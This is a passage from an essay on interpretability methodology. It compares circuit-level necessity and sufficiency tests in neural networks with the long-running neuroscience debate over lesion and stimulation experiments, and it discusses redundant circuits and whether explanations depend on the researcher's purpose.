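Redundancy makes this worse. A network might have two components that can each produce the right answer, where $A$ responds only to English prompts and $B$ responds to both English and French. On English prompts, $A$ and $B$ are equally good minimal circuits. But a researcher who chose $A$ as the explanation would wrongly predict that the network fails on French prompts. Testing the two circuits' behavior on English prompts could not have shown which one to choose.

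To predict a model's behavior on new inputs, we want to know which components could matter on those inputs and what makes them respond. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause errors in their model because they understood how its bracket circuit measured depth. A high faithfulness score alone would not have suggested this prediction.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide broader evidence that causal knowledge helps predict a model's behavior. They tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input, in tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the model was computing the key variables of a known mechanism, and another used the values of those variables. Both predicted correctness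 better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

These methods examine the model's internal state on each new input. They show that a mechanism found on familiar prompts can help us recognize a likely failure, which is easier than predicting the model's behavior from a circuit diagram.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued over these criteria for years. They silence a group of neurons to see whether a behavior stops, and stimulate the same neurons to see whether it starts, much as circuit researchers use noising and denoising. If both happen, neuroscientists often call the neurons "necessary and sufficient" for the behavior.

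Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists who use this phrase misapply formal logic, in which a sufficient condition guarantees the result. Nature's editorial about their paper, *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), gives the example of *eyeless*, a fruit-fly gene that biologists often call necessary and sufficient for a retina to develop, even though a retina needs other genes too. The Yoshiharas also think the phrase has led researchers to overlook important neurons that fail one of the tests, such as the Mauthner cell, which triggers a rapid escape in fish. They recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead, or better still, a full statement of what the experiment showed.

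Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, argues that when neuroscientists stimulate a circuit and a cat chases a mouse, they have shown that their stimulation is enough to make the cat chase in one laboratory setting, but they may still not know how or why cats normally chase mice. The results are also averages over many trials and animals, and may not hold for each animal. Gomez-Marin concludes that "to intervene is not to explain" and that neuroscience needs a better theory of behavior.

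Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the chip from an early Atari game console and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

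Jonas and Kording call the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that are not specific to any game. They doubt that the results would carry over to other games. They suggest that lesions might be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation.

Their experiment gives strong reason not to infer a component's function from its necessity, but that transistor really was necessary, because Donkey Kong would not start without it. The experiment disabled only one transistor at a time, so it could not have revealed which transistors were interchangeable.

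Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the usual vocabulary. They say that biologists use the two words as shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment, and that everyone understands that a gene needs a living organism around it. A redundant gene can be sufficient without being necessary, so the terms have to be separable. They agree that a lesion with no effect shows only that a part isn't essential, because something else may have compensated. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that a brain region called the dentate gyrus can be sufficient to bring back a memory, even though other studies had found it unnecessary.

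Anderson and Sternberg also concede that when researchers manipulate a population of neurons, different members may be responsible for the necessity and sufficiency results. They therefore suggest saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population". The same qualification applies to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

Some researchers regard tests of necessity and sufficiency as a first step that shows where to look. For example, cancer researchers spent decades studying changes that merely accompanied the disease, until genetic tests identified genes that cause it. In The Transmitter's essay *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay takes a position in between. She thinks that lesions and stimulation are useful, but that sufficiency always depends on conditions, which researchers should spend their time identifying.

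Circuit researchers are better placed to do this because they can record every activation and repeat a run exactly. But they still choose the behavior and the prompts, so Gomez-Marin's complaint about arbitrary definitions of behavior applies to them too.

### Does this make explanation subjective?

Even if the right circuit depends on what we want, the usual view is that there is still a fact about how the network works, because the network determines the answer to whichever question we choose for our purpose.

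*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two small networks that do the same arithmetic, one with the computation spread evenly over its neurons and the other with it concentrated in a few. When the researchers repeatedly deleted whichever neuron mattered most, the spread-out network lasted longer. But the concentrated network had many nearly unused neurons, and it could lose 62% of its neurons before accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% for the spread-out one. People who agree on all these measurements can still prefer different networks because they have different aims. Someone who wants a network that is hard to break should choose the spread-out one, and someone who wants a small sufficient circuit should choose the concentrated one.

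Gomez-Marin would reply that the measurements describe what experimenters do. Experimenters do choose the intervention, but how the network responds doesn't depend on anyone's interests. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.2, everyone who runs the same experiment will get that result.

Even a stated purpose rarely determines one precise question. "Remove this knowledge" could mean that the model no longer answers ordinary prompts, or that it cannot relearn the answers after a day of training. Bayazit and colleagues' removals did well by the first standard but less well by the second. Two developers with the same aim could therefore reach different verdicts, with neither making a mistake, if they haven't agreed on what they want to prevent.

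Even a precise question can have several right answers. For example, nearly separate sets of weights can each suppress the same facts. The network determines which sets qualify, but not which one we should report.

The view may also be too generous. ROME can edit a fact at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it, so a successful edit doesn't guarantee understanding. Defenders of the stricter view can add that people use explanations for purposes their authors never considered. For instance, a developer might try to remove a behavior by deleting a circuit published only as sufficient for it.

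A full list of minimal sufficient sets would help with both tasks. If sufficiency is monotonic, we can derive every minimal breaking set from it. So it is reasonable to want an explanation that serves every purpose, but in a network with redundant parts, that explanation will usually have to describe more than one circuit.
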